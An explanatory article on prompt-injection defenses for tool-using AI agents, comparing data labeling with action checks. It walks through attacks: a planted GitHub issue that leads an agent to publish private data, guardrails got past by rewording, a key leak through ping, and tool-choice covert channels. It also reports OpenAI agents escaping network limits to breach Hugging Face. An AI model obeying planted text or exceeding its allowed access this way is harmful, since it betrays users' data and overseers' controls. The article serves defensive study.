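# Labeling data versus checking actions in the security of tool-using language models

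## How untrusted text turns into actions

A language model on its own only produces text. Software lets the model act by giving it tools, which are outside functions such as fetching a web page, reading a mailbox, sending a message or running a command. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with arguments it has chosen. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the model's tool calls. Agents now sort email, edit code and operate web browsers for their users, and much of the text they read comes from strangers.

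In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, and those instructions change what the agent does. Two kinds of defense try to contain the attack from outside the model. One labels data by its source and tracks the labels as the data moves. The other checks each proposed action against a policy, regardless of the data that led to it. The two share most of their mechanisms and differ less than they first appear to.

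### The agent loop

Take a user who asks for a summary of a web page, to go by email to the boss. The task comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, where the page is hostile. An agent handles the request roughly like this:

1. The software assembles a conversation from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
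2. It sends the conversation to the model, which replies with a tool call to fetch the page.
3. The software runs the call and adds the result, the text of the page, to the conversation.
4. It sends the longer conversation to the model. The model writes a summary and proposes a second call, to an email function that takes a recipient and a body.
5. The software sends the mail, adds the confirmation and queries the model once more. The model tells the user that the job is done and proposes no further call, which ends the loop.

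The model retains nothing between queries. Its output at step 4 depends on the conversation so far, parts of which were written by the developer, the user, and whoever controls the page. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The software can mark where the page begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too, and nothing in the model's construction forces it to treat the words between them as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, who says there is no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the system prompt, the user's query and retrieved content. So if the page contains an instruction to send the summary to another address,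 how the model weighs that instruction against the user's request depends only on its training.

Operating systems and databases have mechanisms that help keep data from being treated as instructions, but a language model's context has no equivalent. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives two examples of these mechanisms. Operating systems can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which blocks the simplest ways of running incoming data as code. Databases accept prepared statements, which keep a customer's input separate from the command that uses it.

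A model that ignored every instruction it found in data would not be much use, because users want agents to follow some of them. For example, an agent may learn to call a programming interface from its online documentation, or follow a link because a page recommends it. An attack can also work without an instruction. If a page falsely states that the user's boss has a new email address, the agent may send mail meant for the boss to that address.

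The page does have a legitimate influence on this task, and that is what makes the example awkward for a defense. Its text ought to determine the body of the mail, since the user asked for a summary of it. It ought not to determine the recipient. Fan and colleagues locate the danger in exactly this step, where untrusted content fixes an argument that directs the agent's authority, such as a recipient, a command or a file path. (A page full of falsehoods will still produce a summary full of falsehoods, and control over the recipient does nothing about that.)

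### The GitHub demonstration

The best-known case of the pattern involves GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub provides a server that connects agents to a user's account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how a single issue could cause an agent to use that connection against the account's owner.

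The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pacman game. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the game's repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

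Invariant Labs attacked its own account, so nobody lost anything, but the attack worked on real products and needed no defect in them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstration used no bug in GitHub's server, and that the agent could reach private material because it worked through the user's own account. The owner was allowed to make every call the agent made. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users switch off this safeguard by choosing to always allow calls.

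This kind of attack still worked after it had been publicized. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* demonstrated a similar attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which events in a repository start an agent with no user watching. An issue in a public repository led the agent to read a file from a private repository of the same organization and post the contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording of the request.

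### How far training has gone

The natural remedy is to train models not to follow planted instructions, and developers have made real progress at this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that tested 13 leading models. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which tool call they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks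 succeed.

Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a benchmark that grew out of the competition. An attack had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

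Success rates per attempt make defenses look stronger than they are, though. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, only 0.56% of its tries succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to tune their text against the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated tries raise the odds of detection. Both points are fair, but they offer little reassurance to someone whose agent reads thousands of strangers' messages a week.

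The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the most hopeful view, citing an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic measured that rate with probes flagging malicious incoming content and a classifier blocking dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 3.7% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts. The best result quoted for a trained model is therefore partly due to a check on actions. The Decoder also recalls OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells security services and designed the attacks itself.

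Even if training made attacks succeed much less often, it would not guarantee that the model resists the next wording an attacker tries. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a third-party program. On this view, robust training leaves fewer attacks for the other defenses to stop, but the argument that the system is secure must not depend on it.

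### A check outside the model

If the model is untrusted, another component has to decide which of its proposed actions take effect. In computer security, this component is called a reference monitor. It runs outside the model, receives each protected action before execution, and allows or refuses it according to a policy. Complete mediation is the requirement that every protected action pass through the monitor. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. It includes the monitor, the policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, but not the model.

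Complete mediation is hard to achieve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, broke into systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents used a shared service for downloading software packages that could still make outside requests on their behalf. No external attacker was involved, which is a reason to want a monitor that blocks prohibited actions whatever their cause.

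A monitor also needs a correct list of what to guard. A source is a point where data enters the agent, such as a web page, an email or a database. A sink is a tool call with an effect that matters, such as sending, paying, deleting or publishing. Some sinks look harmless. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but let the network command ping run without approval. Ping looks up the address it contacts by sending a request over the network. Researchers showed that text planted in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys through that lookup.

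In the GitHub demonstration, the sources are the public issue and the private repositories, and the sink is the pull request. A labeling defense marks the data at the sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels with two parts. Confidentiality records who may read the data, and integrity records whether someone untrusted may have influenced it. Microsoft worked with GitHub so that the MCP server can attach these labels to its results. Material from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and material from private repositories is labeled private and trusted. Data derived from both takes the stricter value for each part (the labels form a lattice, so this value is always defined). After the agent reads both, its conversation is therefore marked private and untrusted. The policy forbids posting to a public place in that state, so the monitor allows the reads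 and stops the attack at the pull request.

An action check can stop the attack earlier and with a simpler mechanism. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that compares each repository call with the ones before it and raises a violation if the repository or its owner has changed. Under that rule, the agent can read the issue in the game's repository, but its first attempt to open a private repository fails. The rule also blocks a user who wants to copy a fix between two public repositories, a task that puts no secret at risk and that Microsoft's labels allow.

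An even simpler defense is to check the content of a single call. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets such as access credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan blocks an obvious route for stolen credentials, but it would not have protected the owner in the demonstration, because a salary and a plan to emigrate do not look like credentials. A permission list limited to the game's repository would have worked, also by checking only the call itself, if someone had narrowed the list before the agent started.

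The email task needs the other half of the label, integrity. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, explains the GitHub case as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The redirected summary involves no private data, because the page it summarizes is public, so a confidentiality rule would allow any recipient. The attack violates only integrity, because the wrong party chose the address. This fits Fogel's caution, reported by Poireault, that attacks also work with two of the three elements present.

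Confidentiality can also fail without any planted text. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on public GitHub pages, and traces the leak to coding agents that developers had asked to attach screenshots to their work. The agents published the images during ordinary tasks.

### What the check may consult

A system that labels data still needs a check at the sink. Microsoft describes its method as three steps: label the data, propagate the labels, and check before acting. The last step is a reference monitor. The two approaches therefore differ in what information the monitor can use to make its decision. It can use only the call, meaning the tool and its arguments, as GitHub's scan for credentials does. It can use the call and the agent's past actions, as Invariant Labs' rule does. Or it can use the call and the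 provenance of its data, meaning the record of which sources contributed to each value.

In one run of the email task, the user asks for the summary to go to an accountant at another firm. In another, the user asks for it to go to the boss, but the web page contains text that redirects it to the same accountant. Both times, the agent fetches the page and then proposes an identical call, with the same body and address. A monitor that applies one fixed policy and sees only these actions has to give the same verdict in both runs, so it either blocks the email the user asked for or allows the one the attacker asked for. The runs differ only in where the address came from, and a monitor that searches the user's request or the fetched page for the address has already begun to collect provenance.

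Supporters of action checks can reasonably reply that the policy should be written afresh for each request. If the policy for this task names the boss as the only permitted recipient, a checker can decide whether to allow the call by looking at the call alone. But something has to turn the user's request into a policy before the agent reads the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that existing systems typically use a language model for this, with no guarantee that the policy matches what the user meant. Some requests are also hard to handle this way. If the user wants the summary sent to the author named on the page, the recipient has to come from untrusted text. No one can put that address in the policy beforehand, and a provenance check will also refuse it unless someone has given the page permission to supply it.

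Provenance is hard to track because a model's output doesn't show which inputs shaped it. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once the agent has read the page, the recipient and the body carry the same untrusted label, even if the user typed the boss's address. The monitor must again either block the honest email or let the hijacked one through. Finer records can separate the two arguments, but they enlarge the trusted computing base. For the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, that base includes a description of what each tool's arguments are for and the software that tracks where every value came from. A mistake in either can let an attack through. The case for labels therefore depends on how many harmful calls a monitor can recognize only by their provenance, and on whether anyone can recover that provenance from a language model accurately enough to act on it.

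## Labels on data and who assigns them

A monitor can use the provenance of data only if it can compare it with a policy, and labels make that comparison possible. Combining labels follows a simple mathematical rule. Assigning them when data enters the agent is harder, because someone has to judge which sources to trust, and the monitor enforces the labels strictly even if that judgment is bad.

### Order and join

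Labels need an order. Write a ⊑ b when label b is at least as restrictive as label a. Data may then move from a place marked a to a place marked b. Some pairs of labels may have no order between them. The join of two labels, a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If every pair of labels has a join and also a greatest lower bound, the labels form a lattice. Agent defenses need only the join, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out. Their paper introduced FIDES, the research design behind Microsoft's prototypes, and it describes confidentiality and integrity each in a simple and a richer form:

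| Label | Possible values | More restrictive | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, two levels | public or secret | secret | secret if either input is secret |
| Confidentiality, by reader | the set of people who may read the data | fewer readers | intersection of the sets |
| Integrity, two levels | trusted or untrusted | untrusted | untrusted if either input is untrusted |
| Integrity, by writer | the set of people who may have contributed | more writers | union of the sets |

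Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text that combines the two, because a reader needs permission for both sources. If the same groups could write to the documents instead, any of the four people may have influenced the combined text, because writing to one source is enough.

A full label has both parts, and one label is more restrictive than another only if neither part is looser. With two levels in each part, there are four labels. Trusted-public is at the bottom of the order, and untrusted-secret is at the top. Neither trusted-secret nor untrusted-public is more restrictive than the other, and their join is the top label. The agent's conversation in the GitHub demonstration reached the top label through this join, although neither of its sources had that label.

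A join gives the same result whatever order the data arrives in, and reading the same thing twice changes nothing. A monitor can therefore keep a single label for the whole conversation, the context label, and update it after each result. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for labels that combine a set of readers with a scale of trust levels. They reverse the order and call the operation a meet, but the arithmetic is the same. They also show that the label can tighten only a limited number of times, because each tightening removes at least one reader or one level of trust. With ten users and two trust levels, it can tighten at most eleven times.

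The idea of labeling data comes from military computing. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula modeled a computer that holds documents at several levels of classification. A program cleared for one level may not read above it or write below it, so secrets can't reach lower levels. Kenneth Biba soon reversed the rules to protect integrity, so that a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. In another version of Biba's model, the program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. In 1976, Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* generalized these schemes by showing how a lattice of labels can govern information flows, with each computed value taking the join of its inputs' labels.

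Some agent systems use both versions of Biba's integrity model. GitHub Agentic Workflows can withhold items below a chosen level of trust before the model reads them. Microsoft's prototypes let the agent read untrusted text but restrict what it may do afterward.

### The mailbox example

Microsoft illustrates reader sets with a mailbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another comes from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not authorized to see them early. Priya's message has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

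{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Every recipient of a message must belong to the label. Marco does not, so the agent may not reply to him without Alex's review. If Priya had copied Marco on the original message, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the join would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied without review.

The label catches a leak that a helpful model might cause by answering Marco's question. The example does not involve an attacker or integrity.

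Even a harmless thank-you to Priya needs review, because the label {Alex} excludes her too and the monitor can't detect that the agent took nothing from Marco's message. What the agent may do also depends on what it has read so far. If it answers Marco before opening Priya's message, its label is still {Alex, Marco} and it can send the reply. Once it has read both messages, its label is {Alex} regardless of when it replied.

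### The grain of a label

Whoever assigns the first label can apply it to a tool, the whole result of a call, one item in the result, or a single field. Coarser labels take less work to assign but restrict more harmless data.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a system that labels whole tools. A developer or administrator marks each tool as high or low according to the confidentiality of what it reads, and does the same for the places it writes to. A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers keeps a level for the session and checks every call against it. Ntousakis prefers labeling tools because labeling individual data is hard to do at scale.

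This problem arises in the thesis's own case study, the GitHub attack, where a single tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Marking the tool high treats every public file as secret, while marking it low lets private files out. Ntousakis suggests that developers either split the tool by repository type or have it return a classification with each result, which amounts to labeling results rather than the tool. SAMOS is also stricter than a lattice requires. It stops the attack when a session that has read a public issue tries to open a private repository, whereas the lattice rule would let the agent read the private files but then forbid it to publish.

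GitHub's server puts one label on each result. If a search returns issues from five public repositories and one private repository, the whole result counts as private. According to the documentation of the label package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, this is because the items enter the model's conversation together, where the model can copy any of them anywhere. Separate labels would make a client more likely to release a supposedly public item that had arrived alongside private data. Separate labels become useful only when the software around the model can keep the items apart.

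Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to allow labels on individual fields of a tool's result. The result is usually nested, and a label on any part covers everything inside that part. In a GitHub issue, for example, GitHub assigns the number and a stranger writes the body. With a label on each field, the agent can see the number while the software keeps the body out of the conversation. If the whole result had one label, the software would treat the number as untrusted too.

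### Microsoft's prototypes

In June 2026, Microsoft described prototypes that carry labels through existing products. The labels travel in a metadata field of the Model Context Protocol, so software that doesn't understand them can still use the messages. Both calls and results can have labels, and each label includes a path to the part of the message it covers. In Microsoft's sample call, which posts to a Teams channel, the call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the text to be posted is labeled trusted and readable by two named people. A server can also attach a policy to each tool it offers. Before calling the tool, the client evaluates the policy to decide whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.

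A client can request labels from GitHub's server by adding a setting to its configuration. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the labels for file contents, issue lists and search results date to a version of May 18, 2026. These labels contain the word "private" rather than a list of readers, and the client looks up the readers when data is about to leave. The lookup matters because two private repositories can have different members.

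On the client side, Microsoft worked with GitHub on an experimental flag in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. With the flag on, the program keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every call. So far, it enforces policies only for selected tools of the GitHub server.

The Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents, has a broader labeling module, which is experimental and works only in Python. Microsoft recommends that a tool label each item it returns. A developer can instead set one integrity level for everything the tool returns, or let a tool that only transforms text inherit the combined label of its inputs. Tools that act on the world have settings for whether they may run after the agent has read untrusted data, and how confidential that data may be. Developers can also compute labels without blocking anything, to see what the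 policy would have stopped.

Most MCP servers return no labels, so Microsoft also published a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and write or choose a policy. Using the annotations that tools may already have takes less work. Results of tools that reach the open internet count as untrusted, and results of tools that require a login count as private.

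Servers write their own annotations, however, so a hostile server can annotate itself as it likes. The Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted hints by default. In March 2026, a proposal to add annotations for trust and sensitivity was still a draft. Labels in the metadata field need the same caution, since nothing prevents a malicious server from marking its own text as trusted. A client has to decide which servers may assign labels before it can rely on them.

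### Origin as a stand-in for trust

These systems use the origin of data to decide whether to trust it, which is reasonable only if origin predicts who could have planted an attack. A retrieval tool can work correctly and still return an attacker's text, as GitHub's server did in the demonstration. SAMOS assumes that tools behave correctly. That assumption held in the demonstration, but it does not protect against this kind of attack because SAMOS has no integrity label for the text that a correctly working tool returns.

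A useful integrity label has to reflect who wrote the text. GitHub's rules for its server largely do this. According to pkg.go.dev, branch and tag names count as trusted because creating them requires write access to the repository. Logs from automated builds count as untrusted, even though GitHub's own service returns them, because they repeat text from strangers' pull requests and downloaded packages. Security alerts are also untrusted, since they quote the suspicious code.

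Data from private repositories is harder to label, and the published rules disagree about it. Microsoft describes files and issues from private repositories as trusted. In the package's documentation, files from private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can add them, but issues are untrusted in every repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a five-level scale, and GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* puts every item in a private repository at the second-highest level, "approved".

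Suppose a company's support form files each customer complaint as an issue in a private repository. Microsoft's description would make the customer's text trusted, the package would make it untrusted, and Agentic Workflows would approve it. A repository's privacy determines who can read it, and is only indirect evidence of who wrote its contents. The package has the safer rule, but its treatment of files has a similar gap. A collaborator may commit someone else's library or a customer's log, and the text then gets the collaborator's label.

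Labeling signed content as trusted has a different limit. Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Framework lists signed configuration as an example of trusted data. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the signer read them carefully or meant well, or that nobody had stolen the key. GitHub Next concedes that its own system has an equivalent weakness, because malicious comments still count as approved if an attacker posts them from a maintainer's hijacked account. It falls back on a network firewall, a sandbox and limits on what the agent can output, which restrict actions regardless of the label.

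Labeling data by origin can also mark harmless data as untrusted. Many strangers file honest bug reports, and an agent that sorts incoming issues can't do its job without reading them. GitHub Next suggests a lower threshold for such agents, which lets in issues from more outsiders but increases the risk.

Labeling data by origin works better than filtering it for malicious content. A filter has to recognize each new wording, and an attacker can easily rephrase. Changing the recorded author is much harder because the attacker has to compromise an account or get a maintainer to endorse the text. An integrity label is therefore decent evidence of who could have attacked, but it doesn't reliably show whether the text is true or safe, so a policy that allows every action based on trusted data relies on more than the label establishes.

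### Data without a label

No deployment starts with every source labeled, so a system needs a default label for the rest. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabeled tool output as untrusted and public by default. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because public is the least restrictive confidentiality level. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the agent can post the files' contents anywhere that accepts public data, unless the posting tool also refuses to run after untrusted input. Defaulting to private would prevent this leak, but it would also stop the agent from publishing anything that draws on an unlabeled tool's output.

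Kravchenko and colleagues avoid choosing a default label. In APPA, a result from an unlabeled tool is "unknown", which means that its label is missing, not that it falls between trusted and suspicious. The monitor keeps two records for the conversation: the join of the known labels and a list of unresolved sources. Work continues until a check depends on a missing label.

Suppose an agent working for Alex has read material open to Alex, Priya and Marco, plus an unlabeled document, and proposes to email a summary to Marco. The missing label matters only now, because the monitor must determine who may read the document before it can check the recipient. It runs a cast, which is trusted code registered for this purpose and could, for example, look up the document's sharing list. If the list contains only Alex and Priya, the join becomes {Alex, Priya} and the monitor refuses the email. It also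 refuses if no cast applies or the lookup fails.

Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If this cast's ceiling is the company's staff, the monitor rejects a label that would open the document to everyone. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that late labeling is as safe as labeling everything in advance, provided that no cast returns a label more permissive than the correct one. The ceiling limits the damage from a faulty cast but does not prevent it. If the lookup had wrongly included Marco, who is on the staff, the email would have gone out. The system now judges the data's origin when it acts rather than when it reads, and the code that makes this judgment is now part of the trusted computing base.

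### Adoption

Before these prototypes, labels were rarely used outside research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) covers 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as they stood in April. Eight of the papers proposed trust labels, but none of the systems or plugins offered them. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people limit which tools, files or networks an agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted written policies.

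The survey covers only mechanisms in which a person takes part, and it relies on public documentation. It therefore leaves out Salesforce's platform, which labels data internally without showing users the labels. The survey also requires that labels stay attached to the data and affect later decisions. That would exclude simpler filters such as Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) announced in December 2025. In public repositories, Lockdown mode restricts content from untrusted contributors. It also distinguishes between trusted and untrusted authors, but it does not track the data afterward.

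Wang and colleagues doubt that effort explains the lack of adoption, because designs that need few labels haven't been adopted either. They suggest that people readily judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of a data source as trusted or untrusted. They ran no user study to test this, and they classify most of the eight designs as leaving labeling to developers or security experts, not ordinary users. Coordination seems at least as likely an obstacle, because a label has no effect until a tool supplies it, a client passes it on and a policy at the sink uses it, and no single vendor controls all three.

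The June prototypes begin to remove that obstacle, since Microsoft and GitHub together supplied all the parts. Copilot CLI and the Agent Framework were both among the 21 systems in the survey, so the survey's count of zero is out of date. The change is small so far, because both features are experimental and off by default.

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies its integrity filter to public repositories by default, so the agent sees only items rated "approved" or higher unless a maintainer changes the setting. Private repositories get no filter by default. Agentic Workflows also tracks which data came from private repositories, but GitHub Next says that it does not yet use this information to block anything. The filter can keep a hostile issue away from the agent, but if one gets through, no confidentiality label prevents the agent from copying a private file into a public comment, the route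 that Levi's attack took.

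## How labels spread through a language model

A label on a web page protects nothing unless it also applies to whatever the agent produces from that page. Taint propagation means working out the label of a result from the labels of its inputs. Software can do this for each variable in an ordinary program but not inside a language model, so the usual remedy is to label everything the model writes as strictly as everything it has read.

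### Explicit and implicit flow

Consider a program that reads someone's salary from a private file:

```
salary = read_private_file()
bonus = 0.1 * salary
if salary > 100000: post("Hello")
```

The second line has an explicit flow, because anyone who sees the bonus can work out the salary. The third line has an implicit flow. The posted word contains no data from the file, but a reader who knows the program can tell that the salary is above 100,000 when the program posts the word, and that it isn't when the program posts nothing. Both kinds of flow also matter for integrity. An attacker who could edit the file would control both the bonus and whether the program posts.

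An interpreter can track both flows because it runs every operation itself. For the explicit flow, it gives `bonus` the join of the labels of the values in the calculation. For the implicit flow, it keeps a program-counter label, the join of the labels of all the conditions that led to the current line. Inside the `if`, that label is secret, so the interpreter treats the call to `post` as secret and refuses it.

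Branches that don't run are harder to handle. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses an example from the 1970s to show a leak in CaMeL. In this defense, a model writes a program for each request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. One version of the example starts with two public variables, `flag` and `rich`, both true. If a secret bank balance is high, the program sets `flag` to false. If `flag` is still true, it then sets `rich` to false.

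When the balance is high, the interpreter marks `flag` as secret but skips the line that changes `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public. When the balance is low, `flag` is still public, so the interpreter sets `rich` to false and leaves it public. Either way, `rich` reveals whether the balance is high, and the program may email it to anyone.

The standard fix is to stop the run when code that runs only under a secret condition tries to change a public variable. Stopping leaks up to one bit, because an observer can tell that the run ended early, and most systems accept that leak. In CaMeL, however, the loop that retries failed programs sits outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. A program that leaks one bit per attempt can leak the whole secret over many attempts.

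### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two starting states agree on everything public, whatever secrets they contain. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for all such states,

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂).

Changing the secrets must not change anything the public can see. The salary program fails this test because it posts "Hello" for a salary of 120,000 and nothing for 90,000. The corresponding test for integrity is that changing the untrusted inputs must not change anything trusted.

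Explicit secrecy, which Daniel Schoepe and colleagues proposed in 2016, is weaker. Take one run of the program and let g be the function that repeats the same operations in the same order from any starting state, even a state from which the program would have taken another branch. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such g, that

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

For the run with a salary of 120,000, g posts "Hello" whatever the salary is, so the program passes. If the program posted the bonus instead, g would post 12,000 from one state and 9,000 from the other, so the program would fail. The definition is designed to exclude what an observer learns from which path the program took.

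### Why the output takes the context label

A language model computes each token through arithmetic that mixes all the earlier tokens in the conversation. Software could in principle track labels through every multiplication, but nearly every result would carry the join of the labels on everything the model had read. When a web page leads the model to pick a different tool, the choice comes from the same arithmetic that produces its text, so a monitor has no `if` statement to watch.

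Tracking is sound if it never gives an output a looser label than the data that influenced it requires. Sound tracking has to give all of a model's output the context label. Costa and colleagues accept that this may be too cautious for many outputs. To get a looser label, a system has to show the model less text or rely on an estimate of which text influenced the output.

### The FIDES loop on the email task

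The basic version of FIDES divides the work between a planner and a loop. The planner keeps the conversation and its context label and decides whether to query the model, make a call or finish. The loop carries out those decisions and checks each call against the policy first. In the email task, the labels change as follows:

| Event | Label of the new message | Context label afterward |
|---|---|---|
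| The user asks for the summary | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The model proposes to fetch the page | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The fetch tool returns the page | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The model proposes to email the summary | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |

1. The user's request counts as trusted and public by default. The planner adds it to the conversation and asks for a query to the model.
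2. The loop queries the model and labels the response with the join of the labels of the conversation and the tool list, which is also trusted and public. The response is a call to fetch the page. The planner gives this label to the choice of tool and to each argument.
3. The loop checks the call, which passes, and runs it. It labels the result with the join of the labels of the tool choice, the arguments and all the stored data the tool may have read. The page is untrusted, so the result is too.
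4. The planner adds the page to the conversation and joins its label to the context label, which becomes untrusted. It then asks for another query.
5. The model proposes the email. Its response inherits the untrusted label, and so do the choice of the email tool, the boss's address and the summary.
6. The policy allows a consequential call only if the tool choice and all the arguments are trusted. The loop aborts.

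The loop stops both the hijacked email and the legitimate one. The confidentiality policy, which is the same recipient check as in the mailbox example, would have allowed both.

After each call, the loop also gives any stored data the tool may have written the same label as the result, so a notes file becomes untrusted if the agent saves the summary there. This works only if someone has correctly listed what each tool can read and write. The final reply to the user gets a label but no check, because Costa and colleagues treat replies as harmless. A developer who disagrees can move the check to cover replies.

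### The dispute over implicit flow

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid any call that may write something public after any call that may read something secret. An agent that had opened one private file could then do nothing visible to outsiders for the rest of the conversation. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for smartphone apps, made the same compromise, and they say that an observer could infer only limited information from the agent's decisions.

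Garby and colleagues object that leaks through control can be made efficient. An observer who sees which of n tools the agent calls can distinguish n cases, so one call reveals at most log₂ n bits. They use this count for a value chosen from n fixed tags, but it applies equally to tools. With 16 tools, each call reveals at most 4 bits. A nine-digit account number contains about 30 bits, so eight calls can reveal it. A leak reaches this limit only if the secret determines every choice and all choices are equally likely. An observer who also sees arguments or timing may learn more.

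An honest agent is unlikely to encode an account number in its choice of tools, so an attacker would have to plant instructions to do so. The planted text would make the context untrusted, and the integrity policy would block any consequential call. The basic loop also labels arguments by their context, so even a fixed word like "Hello" counts as secret once the agent has read a secret. Data can still leak through calls that neither policy covers but outsiders can notice. Costa and colleagues give the example of a public web search, which can show up in a site's visitor statistics. How much leaks in practice therefore depends heavily on whether the list of sinks is complete. The gap is wider in the full version of FIDES, where arguments can come from variables with their own labels.

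Another problem is that the formal guarantee requires less than the algorithm enforces. In Costa and colleagues' model, the tools' storage is the data, and the conversation is part of the program. Once a tool has copied a salary into the conversation, the number is a constant in g, so explicit secrecy, read literally, permits the agent to post it. The loop would still block the post because the number carries a secret label. This gap fits Garby and colleagues' complaint that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable.

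One alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that tracks control flow as well as data flow. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. Sending a message to the model joins the message's label with the conversation's label. If the model replies with code, the code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label, so everything it computes has a label at least as restrictive. A program can also clear the conversation or fork it into a temporary copy. It can read a hostile page in a cleared fork and return a labeled value while the main conversation keeps its trusted label. This partly addresses the concern about noninterference, because the restrictions need not spread to everything the agent does afterward.

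Noninterference needs a new definition here because a model's replies are random. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of what an observer sees from two starting states that differ only in hidden data. The strict requirement is μ = ν. LLMbda's theorem is looser, because some runs never finish or get stopped by the monitor, which means that μ and ν may add up to less than 1. It requires a single set of probabilities, with a total of at most 1, that is at least as large as both μ and ν for every outcome. If every run finishes, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise,

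½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

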